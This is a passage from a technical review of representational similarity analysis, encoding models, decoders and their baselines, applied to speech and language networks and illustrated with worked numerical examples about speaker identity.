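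Whether 0.44 is a high correlation depends on how much listeners agree with each other, since no network can match ratings that contradict one another. Researchers estimate the best achievable score, called the noise ceiling, from how much people's ratings differ. Xu and colleagues don't report one. Tang and Groh (2026) estimate one in *VIPBench*, a larger study in which 1,290 people judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. They split the listeners into two random halves and correlated the halves' judgements across 9,800 pairs. Because each half has only half the listeners, they corrected the correlation *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), which gave 0.705. This is the largest share of the variance any network could explain. The best of the 11 networks explained 61% of it, or about 43% of the total variance.

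The ceiling depends on the amount of data as well as on the listeners. In the study by Tang and Groh, the ceiling was about 0.86 for pairs of separate real recordings, with about 40 judgements per pair, and between 0.52 and 0.66 for pairs with an artificial voice, with about 10 per pair. No such ceiling applies when a researcher compares a network only with a property, because there are no listeners to disagree.

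### What the acoustic correlations can show

Xu and colleagues also tested which properties of a voice the networks' distances reflect. They took 29 acoustic measures of each recording, built an RDM from the differences in each measure, and correlated each RDM with the networks' distances. Speaking rate, the average frequencies of the first four formants and one measure of voice quality had some of the strongest correlations across conditions. The highest correlation for Cantonese pairs was 0.47, for how much the voice's energy falls off between 2 and 5 kilohertz. The highest for English pairs was 0.43, for cepstral peak prominence, which measures how regularly the voice vibrates. Average pitch had a correlation of 0.30 for English pairs.

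Separate correlations can't show which of these measures matters by itself, because many of them vary together. Formant dispersion, for example, is calculated from the formant frequencies, so a network sensitive to one would also correlate with the other. Speaker identity can also produce correlations, because the networks were trained to place recordings of the same woman close together, and those recordings tend to be similar in every measure that is stable for her. Any stable measure could therefore correlate with the networks' distances even if the networks didn't use it.

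A low correlation is also hard to interpret. In the four-recording example, the speaker RDM had a Spearman correlation of 0 even though the layer separated the speakers perfectly, because the sentence had a larger effect. A stronger acoustic measure could hide a weaker one in the same way.

A joint regression would help with both problems, but 55 pairs per language from 10 women are too few for all 29 measures. It would need more speakers or a few groups of measures chosen in advance. Leaving out the 40 same-speaker pairs would be a simpler way to check the effect of speaker identity.

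The same check would be useful for the correlations with listeners. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, used 27,697 pairs of celebrity recordings that listeners had rated for similarity. An RDM that encoded only whether both recordings had the same speaker had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the ratings. A network can therefore score highly without capturing which different people sound alike. About 18% of the pairs that Xu and colleagues used had the same speaker, compared with 39% in Chen, Dong and colleagues' data, so the effect on Xu and colleagues' results may be smaller.

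### Whether distance measures how similar two speakers are

All these analyses assume that the distance between two activation vectors is a meaningful measure of how similar the speakers are. Elbanna doubts this. In one experiment, 105 people heard 100 pairs of three-second recordings and decided whether each pair came from the same speaker. They were right 78% of the time. Elbanna compared their accuracy on each pair with four measures of distance or correlation between the activations in a middle layer of HuBERT. Two of the measures, including cosine distance, correlated weakly with accuracy, and the other two had no significant correlation with it. No measure correlated significantly with accuracy when the same-speaker and different-speaker pairs were analyzed separately.

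The choice of pairs may explain much of this. Elbanna made the task difficult by selecting same-speaker pairs that were unusually far apart in HuBERT and different-speaker pairs that were unusually close together. This left only a narrow range of distances, which weakens any correlation. Elbanna also added white noise to one recording in each pair after computing the distances. A large distance should make different speakers easier to tell apart but the same speaker harder to recognise, so the two effects can cancel when all pairs are analysed together. The experiment shows that distance is a poor guide for pairs chosen to be misleading, but it provides little evidence about ordinary pairs.

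Elbanna's second experiment used a linear decoder instead of listeners. The decoder was trained to identify 630 speakers from HuBERT's activations, and Elbanna counted how often it mistook each speaker for someone else. The counts had almost no correlation with the distances (between −0.02 and 0.03). But the analysis used one distance value per speaker, apparently an average over all the other speakers. A decoder is most likely to confuse a speaker with the few speakers closest to them, and those few distances hardly affect an average over 629 people. Comparing each pair's number of confusions with that pair's distance would be a better test.

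Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for part of Elbanna's concern. They trained five kinds of speaker-recognition network with seven training objectives each and compared the distances with listeners' ratings, using only pairs of different speakers. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.50 and had almost no relation to how accurately the networks recognised speakers. They depended much more on the training objective, and were lowest for networks trained to classify speakers and highest for those trained to match each recording to the average of the same speaker's other recordings.

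The networks whose distances matched listeners' ratings least spread speakers over many directions. When Chen and colleagues limited one of these networks to three output dimensions, its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but it became much worse at recognising speakers. A network can therefore tell voices apart very accurately even when the distances between them are a poor guide to which voices sound alike to people.

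## Why encoding models and similarity analysis can disagree

An encoding model and RSA can disagree about the same layer, even though both depend on the same summary of its activations. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) shows this shared dependence for brain data, and the mathematics also holds for networks.

### The matrix behind both methods

Let X again be the table of activations, with a row for each of N recordings and a column for each of P units, after subtracting each unit's average. The summary is

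G = XXᵀ/P,

which has a row and a column for every recording. To get the entry for recordings *i* and *j*, the researcher multiplies their activations unit by unit, adds up the products and divides by P. The sum of products is called the inner product of the two recordings. It is large when the same units are above average for both recordings and the same units are below average for both.

The distances in RSA follow directly from G. The squared Euclidean distance between two recordings, divided by the number of units, is

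dᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ.

A researcher can also recover G for the centred activations from the full set of squared distances, so any hypothesis about these distances is also a hypothesis about G.

The link to the encoding model X = YB + E is the ridge penalty's assumption that the weights in B follow a bell curve centred on zero. If every weight has variance ω, the features are expected to produce

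G = ωYYᵀ.

With one-hot speaker columns, YYᵀ has a 1 for every pair of recordings by the same person and a 0 for every other pair. The distance formula then gives 0 for pairs with the same speaker and 2ω for pairs with different speakers, which is the speaker RDM apart from the scale. Ridge regression on speaker columns and RSA with the speaker RDM therefore start from the same hypothesis.

Encoding models adjust to the data more than standard RSA does. An encoding model fits a weight for every feature in every unit, so it can give pitch far more weight than loudness. Standard RSA fits no weights, so the researcher decides in advance how much each feature counts when building the model RDM.

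Suppose a layer depends only on pitch and loudness, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve. They move the activations in perpendicular directions, and the effect of pitch is three times as large. An encoding model with both features can predict the activations perfectly, with an R² of 1. For RSA, the researcher might add the squared differences in pitch and loudness with equal weight. The layer's squared distances weight them 9 to 1, so the correlation is only

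(9 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(1² + 1²)) = 0.78.

The encoding model shows that pitch and loudness are enough to predict the layer's activations, and RSA shows that the layer doesn't weight them equally. If the researcher fits a weight to each property's RDM, as in the joint regression described earlier, the weights are 9 and 1 and the correlation rises to 1.

The penalty brings the encoding model closer to standard RSA, because it favours weights of a particular size. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte therefore treat it as part of the hypothesis. Without a penalty, an encoding model tests only whether the activations are a linear combination of the features, in any proportions. In their simulations, unpenalised models became impossible to tell apart once they had about as many features as there were experimental conditions. The penalty matters less as the amount of data increases, and with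 hundreds of thousands of frames from a network without measurement noise, the data will usually determine the proportions.

Neither method can identify one set of features as the right one. If pitch and loudness contribute equally to a layer, their sum and difference, suitably scaled, produce exactly the same G as pitch and loudness themselves. So a researcher who finds that pitch and loudness fit well can't conclude that the layer codes them separately. This is the mathematical reason why Kriegeskorte and Douglas urge caution about alternative feature sets.

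Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte also compared how often each method identifies the correct hypothesis. They simulated fMRI data for five finger movements, 31 combinations of finger movements and 96 pictures, so they knew which hypothesis was correct for each data set. Penalised encoding models and a form of RSA that accounts for the dependence between distances both came within about three percentage points of the best possible method, with no significant difference between them. Simpler forms of RSA that only correlate the distances did about 10 points worse in two of the three experiments.

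The comparison favours the methods because the simulated data met their assumptions. Still, it suggests that when an encoding model and a careful RSA disagree about real data, a likely cause is that the researcher used them to test different hypotheses or scored them differently.

### One layer, three tests

A larger invented layer shows how much the scores can differ. It has 100 dimensions, and Anna and Ben each contribute half of the recordings. The first dimension is +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, plus variation between recordings with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 99 are unrelated to the speaker and vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a variance of 1.

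A decoder needs only the sign of the first dimension. It makes a mistake when the variation between recordings exceeds 1, or ten standard deviations, so its accuracy is practically 100% once it has enough training data to find that dimension.

The encoding model predicts +1 or −1 in the first dimension and zero in the others, because the speaker columns say nothing about them. It explains a variance of 1. The total variance is 1.01 in the first dimension and 99 in the rest, so

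R² = 1/100.01 ≈ 0.01.

For RSA, the researcher correlates the squared distances between recordings with the speaker RDM. In each unrelated dimension, the difference between two recordings has a variance of 2. The square of that difference averages 2 and has a variance of 8. Together, the 99 unrelated dimensions add an average of 198 to the squared distance and 792 to its variance. The first dimension adds an average of 0.02 when the two recordings share a speaker and 4.02 when they don't.

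So recordings by different people are farther apart by 4 on average, with squared distances of about 202 instead of 198. About half of the pairs have different speakers, so this gap adds 4² × ¼ = 4 to the variance of the distances. Variation within the first dimension adds another 0.16, which makes the total about 796 and the standard deviation 28.2. The speaker RDM, with equal numbers of zeros and ones, has a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is the gap times the RDM's standard deviation, divided by that of the distances:

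4 × 0.5 / 28.2 ≈ 0.07.

Whether a correlation of 0.07 is detectable depends on the number of recordings. With 100 recordings, shuffling the speaker labels gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so 0.07 would be easy to distinguish from chance. With 20 recordings, the standard deviation is about 0.05, and a correlation of 0.07 could easily be chance.

Changing the layer shows what each score depends on:

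| Layer | Decoding accuracy | Encoding R² | RSA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | almost 100% | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| Standard deviation in the first dimension raised from 0.1 to 1 | 84% | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| 90 of the 99 unrelated dimensions removed | almost 100% | 0.100 | 0.229 |

The distance between Anna's and Ben's averages is the same in all three rows. The decoder measures this distance against the variation along the most useful direction, the encoding model against the layer's total variance, and RSA against the spread of all the distances. Removing the 90 unrelated dimensions therefore hardly affects the decoder, but it multiplies the encoding score by ten and more than triples the RSA correlation.

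Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte prove that G determines how well a linear decoder can recover any property, provided that the noise is equal in every direction or the researcher has rescaled the activations to make it equal. Under that condition, if f is a column with one number per recording, such as +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, the quality of the best decoder depends only on fᵀGf. The noise is unequal in the invented layer, where recordings by the same person vary ten times less along the first dimension than along any other, and the decoder uses this difference.

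Mahalanobis distance applies the same rescaling within RSA. Dividing each dimension by its within-speaker standard deviation makes the average squared distance about 200 for the same speaker and 600 for different speakers, and raises the correlation with the speaker RDM from 0.07 to 0.97. RSA can therefore agree with either the encoding model or the decoder, depending on the distance used.

The example is unusually simple because a single unit encodes the speaker. That unit has an R² of 0.99, so it would be obvious in a histogram of the units' scores. If a rotation spread the speaker information evenly over all 100 units, each would have an R² of only 0.01 and none would stand out. The pooled R², the Euclidean distances and the accuracy of a linear decoder that can combine all the units would stay the same. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte point out that G does not depend on how concentrated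 the information is. That concentration would matter if a later stage received input from only some of the units.

### Fitting weights to the distances

Some newer methods combine parts of the two approaches. A metric-learning encoding model predicts distances, as RSA does, but fits weights to the properties, as an encoding model does. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues used this method to compare language models in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024). The 2026 version of the paper covers 43 models from 10 families.

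For each pair of sentences, they make a column Dᵢⱼ with one entry per linguistic property, coded as in a model RDM (0 or 1 for tense, for example). The predicted distance is

d̂ᵢⱼ = √(DᵢⱼᵀWDᵢⱼ).

W is a table of weights with a row and a column for each property. With two properties, the expression under the root is

w₁₁D₁² + w₂₂D₂² + 2w₁₂D₁D₂.

The first two weights measure how much a difference in each property separates two sentences. The third, an interaction, increases or decreases the distance when the sentences differ in both properties. In the earlier layer with four recordings, weights of 1 for the speaker, 9 for the sentence and 0 for the interaction would reproduce every distance. Jalouzot and colleagues require W to be positive definite, which keeps the expression under the root positive whenever two sentences differ in some property.

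They choose W to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. This correlation uses ranks, which change abruptly as the weights change, so they optimise a smooth approximation in small steps. To measure a property's importance, they shuffle its distances on held-out sentences and record how much the correlation falls. They prefer this to using the weights as the measure, because the weights depend more on the scale of the properties and the correlations between them.

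Jalouzot and colleagues used about 7,700 artificial sentences described by 12 properties, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of particular words, and balanced the design to keep the properties from varying together. They took the activations at the last token, the only token at which these models have processed the whole sentence. The correlation on held-out sentences was about 0.2 in early and late layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle layers, where the type and position of the relative clause were often the most important properties.

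Jalouzot and colleagues then compared the importance profiles across models. Release date was the best predictor of how similar two models' profiles were, followed by model family, while the broad type of architecture contributed little. They treat release date as a stand-in for many changes in design and training that happened together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The profiles also describe only the part of the arrangement that the 12 properties capture, which is small given the correlation of 0.2.

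An earlier paper, *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations* (2024), claims that the method produces fewer false positives than decoding. This is plausible when properties vary together, because a decoder trained on one property can succeed by using another, while the metric-learning model can include both. An ordinary encoding model with several feature sets has the same advantage.

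The second claim is that the method can detect information spread over many units, which models fitted to one unit at a time can miss. The invented layer partly supports this, since the speaker is hard to notice in any one unit after the rotation. But as long as all units share one penalty, the encoding model's pooled R² is 0.01 both before and after the rotation, so the weakness comes from judging the units one by one.

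A metric-learning model wouldn't help with the invented layer either. If the speaker is the only property, any positive weight leaves the distances in the same order, so the correlation stays at about 0.07. Standard RSA counts every unit equally. *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* (Kaniuth and Hebart, 2022) describes a method that instead fits a weight to each feature, meaning a unit or a voxel, to improve the match between the two RDMs.

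In the invented layer, this method could give all the weight to the first unit, which would raise the correlation with the speaker RDM to 0.98. After the rotation, the method would hardly help, because no selection of units isolates the speaker. Where it does help, the result is close to that of a decoder. It shows that the speaker can be recovered from the layer, but no longer shows how much of the layer's arrangement is due to the speaker.

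### A disagreement about voices in the brain

In *Reconstructing voice identity from noninvasive auditory cortex recordings*, Lamothe, Thoret and colleagues (2026) ran an encoding analysis and RSA on the same brain data, and the results partly conflicted. As in many brain studies, the predictors come from the networks and the target is the brain responses.

They trained two autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on 182,000 quarter-second voice clips from 405 speakers of eight languages. Each network compressed a clip's spectrogram from 8,421 values to 128. One network was linear, and the other was a variational autoencoder, which uses nonlinear steps and constrains how the compressed values are distributed.

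Three people then each listened to about 12,000 other clips during more than ten hours of fMRI scanning. Lamothe and colleagues estimated one map of brain activity per speaker and averaged each network's 128 values over that speaker's clips. They compared the maps with the averages in four regions: the primary auditory cortex and the posterior, middle and anterior temporal voice areas. The voice areas respond more to voices than to other sounds.

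The encoding models predicted each voxel's response to speakers who were not in the training data. The linear network did better in the primary auditory cortex and in the posterior and anterior voice areas. In the middle voice area, the two networks didn't differ significantly.

The variational network did better in RSA. Lamothe and colleagues correlated each network's RDM with 24 brain RDMs, one for each combination of three listeners, two hemispheres and four regions. Five correlations were significant for the variational network and one for the linear network. They also tested directly whether the variational network did better than the linear one. Only two differences were significant, both from the same listener. These tests were one-tailed, so they couldn't have detected an advantage for the linear network.

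Fitted weights may explain the conflict. The encoding model can give each of the 128 values a different weight for every voxel, while RSA used cosine distance on the unweighted values. The linear network may contain the information needed to predict the voxels, but in different proportions from the brain. In that case, reweighting its values within RSA should remove much of the variational network's advantage. The two networks did contain similar amounts of information about the speakers. A linear classifier choosing among 119 speakers was right 40.5% of the time with the linear network and 38.4% with the variational one.

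The two analyses also tested significance differently. The encoding comparison treated each voxel as an observation, with 198 in the primary auditory cortex, though neighbouring voxels share noise and all came from three people. The RSA tests against zero shuffled the speakers. A small but consistent difference across voxels can therefore look very certain in the encoding analysis, while a similar difference in RSA might not reach significance. This makes it hard to say how strongly the two sets of results conflict.

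In the reviews that eLife published with the article by Lamothe and colleagues, one reviewer objected that results significant in one person out of three are a weak basis for general conclusions, because studies with so few participants rely on finding the effect in each of them. The reviewer also pointed out that estimating one brain map per speaker already biases the analysis towards speaker identity, and asked for baselines showing how much of the brain activity a model could explain at best.

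Another reviewer found it unclear whether the variational network captured abstract speaker identity or simpler acoustic properties such as pitch, and whether the speakers had all said the same things. Lamothe and colleagues replied that they had used many short excerpts in several languages to reduce the influence of content. They couldn't test the role of pitch because they couldn't measure it reliably in such short clips. They also toned down several claims and added encoding results for wav2vec and HuBERT. No network was clearly best, and different networks predicted different voxels better.

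### Equivalent codes with different distances

RSA can also make two networks look different even when they work equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that this can happen when the inputs are symmetric, like directions on a circle, where no direction is special.

Their simplest network has four units with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Suppose the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a researcher tests the network with inputs in these four directions. Each input gives one unit an activation of 1 and the others zero, so the squared distance between the activation patterns of any two inputs is 2.

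In a second network, the preferred directions are shifted by 45 degrees. Each of the same four inputs now activates two units at 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one active unit. The squared distance is 1 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. This RDM shows a circular arrangement that the first network's RDM lacks, yet a linear readout recovers the direction perfectly from both networks.

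Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a shift leaves all inner products unchanged only if it rotates or reflects the activations. The shift doesn't do this for units like these, which are inactive for half of the inputs. They also found that ordinary training can make a network's units drift around the circle, so that its RDM keeps changing while its performance stays the same. The effect also appeared in networks trained on images.

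The choice of test inputs accounts for part of the problem, and it affects encoding models too. A regression on the sine and cosine of direction, fitted to the same four inputs, gives an R² of 0.67 for the first network and 1 for the second. With inputs spread evenly around the circle, R² is 0.84 for both networks, and their RDMs correlate equally with an RDM of angular differences. The two networks' RDMs still differ pair by pair, so the confound remains when a researcher compares one network with another.

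The two networks are interchangeable only for tasks that treat every direction alike. If vertical and horizontal lines had a special role in the task, the shift could matter, and a difference between the RDMs would be informative. Speech has no obvious symmetry as exact as a circle's, so it is unclear how much this affects comparisons of speech networks.

### Similar distances from different computations

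The opposite error is to infer from two similar RDMs that two systems process their inputs in the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give a simple counterexample in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They describe birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles as points in a two-dimensional space. The similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between them in one system, and only on the angle between them as seen from the origin in the other.

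When Dujmović and colleagues compared the two systems using birds and bicycles, the similarities were highly correlated, because objects that were far apart also lay in different directions. When they compared the same systems using dogs and aeroplanes, distance and direction no longer matched, and the correlation was low. The first set of inputs had a confound that made different computations look alike, which Dujmović and colleagues call a mimic effect. They call the score's dependence on the inputs a modulation effect. They report both effects in further studies with recordings from primate and human brains, and argue that the hierarchical categories in popular image datasets make such confounds likely.

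Suppose one network arranges voice recordings by pitch and another by formants. In a corpus of men and women, both networks would place men's voices far from women's, so their RDMs would correlate. If the corpus contained only women, the correlation might largely disappear.

Confounded inputs can mislead encoding models just as easily. In one case, object labels predicted responses in early visual areas because the labels correlated with motion. With either method, the researcher can include a known confound in the analysis alongside the property. Dujmović and colleagues warn that this doesn't help with confounds nobody has thought of, which are hard to rule out for complex inputs. Testing whether the result holds for a different selection of inputs is therefore more informative than finding a higher correlation on the same inputs.

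### What similarity implies about decoding

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that similarity scores are related to the information that can be decoded from a network, but the relationship concerns an average over many properties.

Suppose two networks process the same recordings, and a researcher assigns an arbitrary number to each recording as a target. For each network, the researcher finds the weighted sum of activations that best matches the target, with a penalty on large weights. The two sums give two columns of predictions, and their inner product measures how well the predictions agree. Harvey and colleagues average this agreement over random targets that are uncorrelated between recordings. The result is proportional to the sum of the products of matching entries in the two networks' G matrices.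 After scaling, it is

CKA = Σᵢⱼ G₁ᵢⱼG₂ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ G₁ᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ G₂ᵢⱼ²).

This is linear CKA, a close relative of RSA. A high CKA therefore means that linear decoders on the two networks would give similar predictions for a typical random target. With a different penalty, the same average gives a score based on canonical correlations.

Speaker identity is not a typical random target. Take the invented layer with 100 dimensions and a copy without the first dimension. With many recordings, the CKA between them is

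99 / (√(99 + 1.01²) × √99) ≈ 0.995.

A decoder can identify the speaker almost perfectly from the original but not at all from the copy. The score is still close to 1 because the two match in the other 99 dimensions.

Harvey and colleagues also study Procrustes distance, the distance that remains after rotating or reflecting one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. With suitable scaling, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the decoders' predictions. A small average difference guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two G matrices is concentrated in a few dimensions. If the difference between the matrices is spread over many dimensions, the decoders can agree well on average even though the Procrustes distance is large.

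*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for two networks to be functionally similar. The invented layer shows that a high but imperfect CKA is not sufficient, because the remaining 0.005 may reflect a difference in the only property the researcher cares about. Whether two networks count as similar also depends on which transformations the researcher allows. Two networks that differ after any rotation may match perfectly after a more flexible transformation.

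A researcher asking about one property doesn't need to average over many decoding targets. Harvey and colleagues suggest that their comparison of decoders could use a fixed target chosen for a specific hypothesis. If that target were the speaker and there were enough recordings, the agreement between the invented layer and its copy would fall close to zero.

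## Checking the result against simpler explanations

Suppose a decoder uses a layer's activations to identify which of 251 speakers is in a recording, and it is right 64% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing. The activations clearly carry information about the speaker, but so did the recording, and the network may have done little to transform it. To find out what the network contributed, the researcher runs the same test on simpler vectors for the same recordings, called baseline representations. Another comparison keeps the activations and replaces the labels.

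| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Raw input, such as a spectrogram | The property was already easy to read from the sound |
| Untrained network with the same architecture | The architecture makes the property easy to read, whatever the weights |
| Simpler trained representation | A much simpler kind of learning is enough |
| Random labels | The decoder memorises individual inputs |

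The first three work for encoding models and RSA as well as for decoders.

### The raw input and untrained networks

For a fair comparison, the measures of the raw input should cover the same stretch of sound as the activations. The acoustic measures that Shen and colleagues used cover only about 20 milliseconds, so the researcher should average them over each recording and attach the average to every frame. The researcher should also match the number of columns, which can be done by reducing the activations to their main principal components.

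An untrained network's weights are random, but its activations still depend on its input, so a decoder can often recover some information about a property from them. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, measured how much information about speech sounds can be recovered this way by comparing three trained speech networks with untrained copies. The networks were a transformer that transcribes speech and two recurrent networks, which process sound one step at a time and carry information forward. One recurrent network transcribed speech, and the other matched spoken captions to pictures.

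When Chrupała and colleagues decoded speech sounds from single frames in the recurrent networks, the sounds became easier to decode at higher layers even when the weights were random. Each layer mixes in information from neighbouring frames, which probably helps the decoder. In the picture-matching network, the trained and untrained scores were close at every layer. When they averaged over whole recordings instead, the trained network scored higher than the untrained one from the first recurrent layer onwards. If they had used only the single-frame decoder, they would have concluded that training hardly affected how these networks encode speech sounds. They recommend always running the analysis on an untrained network too.

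RSA on single frames gave low correlations for both trained and untrained networks. Chrupała and colleagues suggest this may be because few pairs of frames share a speech sound. If one pair in 25 does, the model RDM has a standard deviation of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 if it had equal numbers of zeros and ones. The same small difference in distance between matching and non-matching pairs then produces a correlation less than half as large. With 251 equally common speakers, the correlation would be about an eighth of its value in the balanced case. A low RSA score for speaker identity is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the untrained network's score than with zero.

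More recent studies have made the comparison for speaker identity. In *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained linear decoders to identify 40 LibriSpeech speakers from single frames. In untrained networks, accuracy rose from layer to layer. The researchers suggest that the later layers in effect average over the whole recording, which would emphasise information about the speaker.

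In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and Data2Vec, the speaker was harder to decode than in the untrained networks. Mohamed and colleagues list both models as "base-960h", which is also the name of public versions tuned for transcription. If they used those versions, the tuning could explain the low scores, since Shen and colleagues found that tuning for transcription makes the speaker harder to decode in the top layers.

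Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, compared an untrained wav2vec 2.0 network with four networks, each trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese. They tested each network on 40 speakers per language in those four languages and Thai. Accuracy in identifying speakers was usually highest around layers 2 to 4 and lower in layers 5 to 9. Speech sounds were easier to identify when the training and test languages matched, but speakers were not. Gubian and colleagues report scores below the untrained network's only in the last two layers of the French network, and they have no explanation for this.

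If a trained network scores below an untrained one, the information may still be present but harder for a linear decoder to read. A high score in a late layer should also be compared with the untrained network's, because accuracy can rise with depth even without training. Shen and colleagues tested only trained networks, so we don't know how much of the 94.5% depends on training. Architecture alone can't explain their whole pattern, since accuracy dips in the middle layers and again at layer 11.

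A trained network's clear advantage over an untrained one doesn't show what kind of training produced it. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) therefore includes a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 600 hours of non-speech sounds. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues report in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) that training in general made acoustic properties easier to predict, while only properties of speech sounds, words and sentences seemed to require training on speech. If speaker information resembles the acoustic properties, a network trained on non-speech sounds might do nearly as well as one trained on speech.

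Huo and Dunbar changed one part of the training at a time. HuBERT first learns to predict labels made by clustering sounds, then is retrained on labels made by clustering its own activations. Huo and Dunbar found that this retraining lowered the correlation between the final layers and speaker identity, while changing the training objective had no comparable effect.

### Random labels

A decoder can also score well by memorising, for example by learning that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this capacity directly. For English part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags, the procedure has four steps:

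1. Draw a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. "Walk" might become an adjective.
2. Relabel the corpus so that every occurrence of a word has its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of decoder on the same activations with the new labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the decoder's selectivity.

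The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the decoder can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, an early language network, and obtained these results in percent and percentage points:

| Decoder and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
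| Hidden layer of 10 units, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two decoders are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces accuracy and makes memorising harder.

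Selectivity also changes the comparison with an untrained network. A decoder predicts real tags only 0.3 points more accurately from layer 2 than from an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. But individual words are harder to recognise from layer 2, so Hewitt and Liang argue that the decoder must be relying on something the network learned from context.

Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on the activations as well as the decoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where the two are hard to separate, because its decoder works by prompting the language model itself. This decoder scored 74.5% on random tags, 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, it was the worst decoder in the study, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels measures only the decoder, since activations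 that identify each word clearly make any labelling of words easier to learn.

High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds either. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in stating that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. If a studio recorded all the women with one microphone and all the men with another, a decoder could predict sex perfectly from the microphone. Random groupings of the same speakers would still be hard to learn, so selectivity would be high even though the decoder was relying on the microphone.

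Shuffling names among the 251 speakers can't serve as a control for speaker identity, because the names are already arbitrary and shuffling them leaves the task unchanged. To test whether the decoder recognises chapters instead of voices, the researcher could take two chapters read by each LibriSpeech reader and combine them at random into invented speakers. One invented speaker might consist of a chapter read by Anna and a chapter read by Ben. For real and invented speakers alike, the training and test sets would each include recordings from both chapters. If the decoder identified the invented speakers about as well as the real ones, its accuracy on real speakers might not depend on anything that a person's chapters have in common.

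Kilgallen and colleagues' arbitrary groups of images worked similarly. Holding out whole chapters is the better remedy when the data allow it.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses random labels to control for a known confound, position in the text. Its decoders predict whether activations taken from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder might only be detecting position. One control gives every position its own random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves only the link between position and success. All 50 decoders at the layers the paper focuses on did better than the second control, so they weren't relying on position alone. In a speech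 study, shuffling "happy" and "angry" labels within each speaker would test whether an emotion decoder detects anything besides who is talking.

For a property measured in numbers, such as pitch, the researcher can shuffle the values and compare errors. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, did this for the locations of cities, averaging over ten shuffles. Their score is

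1 − (error with real values) / (error with shuffled values).

If a decoder misses pitch by 12 hertz on average with real values and by 40 with shuffled ones, the score is 0.7.

### What the activations add to a baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the network's can mislead when the two contain different information about the property. Suppose a decoder identifies 60% of speakers from average pitch and formants, 50% from a layer's activations, and 85% from both together. Adding the layer to the acoustic measures raises accuracy by 25 points, even though subtraction gives −10.

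Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues proposed this second calculation in a later paper. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one decoder on the baseline B joined to the activations H, and another on B joined to a row of zeros, which keeps the number of columns the same. The conditional score is

performance(B and H) − performance(B and zeros).

Performance is measured in bits, based on how much probability the decoder gives to the correct answer. For ELMo, with its own input word vectors as the baseline, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap was half as large. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer language network, plain subtraction showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. The conditional scores showed that only the part already available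 in the input vectors faded. For names and sentiment, the two calculations agreed.

Conditional probing resembles the unique contribution in an encoding model, but it predicts the speaker from the activations instead of the reverse. In the invented layer with 100 dimensions, the activations could predict the speaker much better than a weak acoustic baseline does alone, even if the speaker columns explained only 1% of the variance in the activations. A poorly measured baseline can inflate either score.

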